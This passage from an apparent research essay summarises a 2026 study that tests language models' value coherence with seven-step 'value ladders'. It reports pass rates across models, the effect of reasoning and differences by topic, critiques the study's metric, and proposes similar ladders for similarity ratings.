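Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for such circles with "value ladders", each containing seven versions of an outcome from worst to best. One ladder starts with a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes and ends with the person feeling happier than ever before. They had models choose between every step of 100 ladders and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times for each comparison. Against the same alternative, a model should choose a better version of an outcome at least as often as a worse one.

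When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. But when they compared each step with a fixed alternative, they chose better steps at least as often as worse ones all the way up the ladder in only 59.5% of cases. MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, a web summary from the researchers' lab, gives an example in which the alternative was saving one alligator from death. GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose ten minutes of happiness for a person over saving the alligator more often when the happiness was mild than when it was ordinary.

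This is good evidence that a model can identify the better of two outcomes without consistently choosing it. But the 59.5% figure probably makes models look less coherent than they are, because a single small dip fails the whole sequence. With 20 choices per step, one different choice changes a step's result by five percentage points. Most sequences followed the expected trend, and in 77.2% of them the trend was statistically significant.

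The test is also lenient in that a sequence that never changes passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but the lowest share of sequences with a significant trend, 58.0%. Some of its passes may come from outcomes that always won or always lost against the alternative. This pattern is consistent with coherent values, because a model might value a life more than any amount of human happiness, but it gives the model little opportunity to fail. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, which could have helped it.

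Letting models reason raised pass rates in several cases. The pass rate of GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, rose from 25.3% to 58.2%, above the 41.3% for the full-size GPT-5.4 without reasoning. Without reasoning, models were least consistent about personal freedom and religion. Their average pass rates on these topics were 38% and 40%, compared with 68% for questions about saving lives and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training data.

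Researchers could build ladders for similarity ratings as well. One ladder might start with loyalty that allows open disagreement and end with loyalty that requires following every order. The rated similarity between loyalty and obedience should rise with each step. If it jumped up and down instead, researchers would have reason to distrust the map, even without knowing the correct similarity of any pair. A steady rise would support the organisation reading, but not the priority reading.
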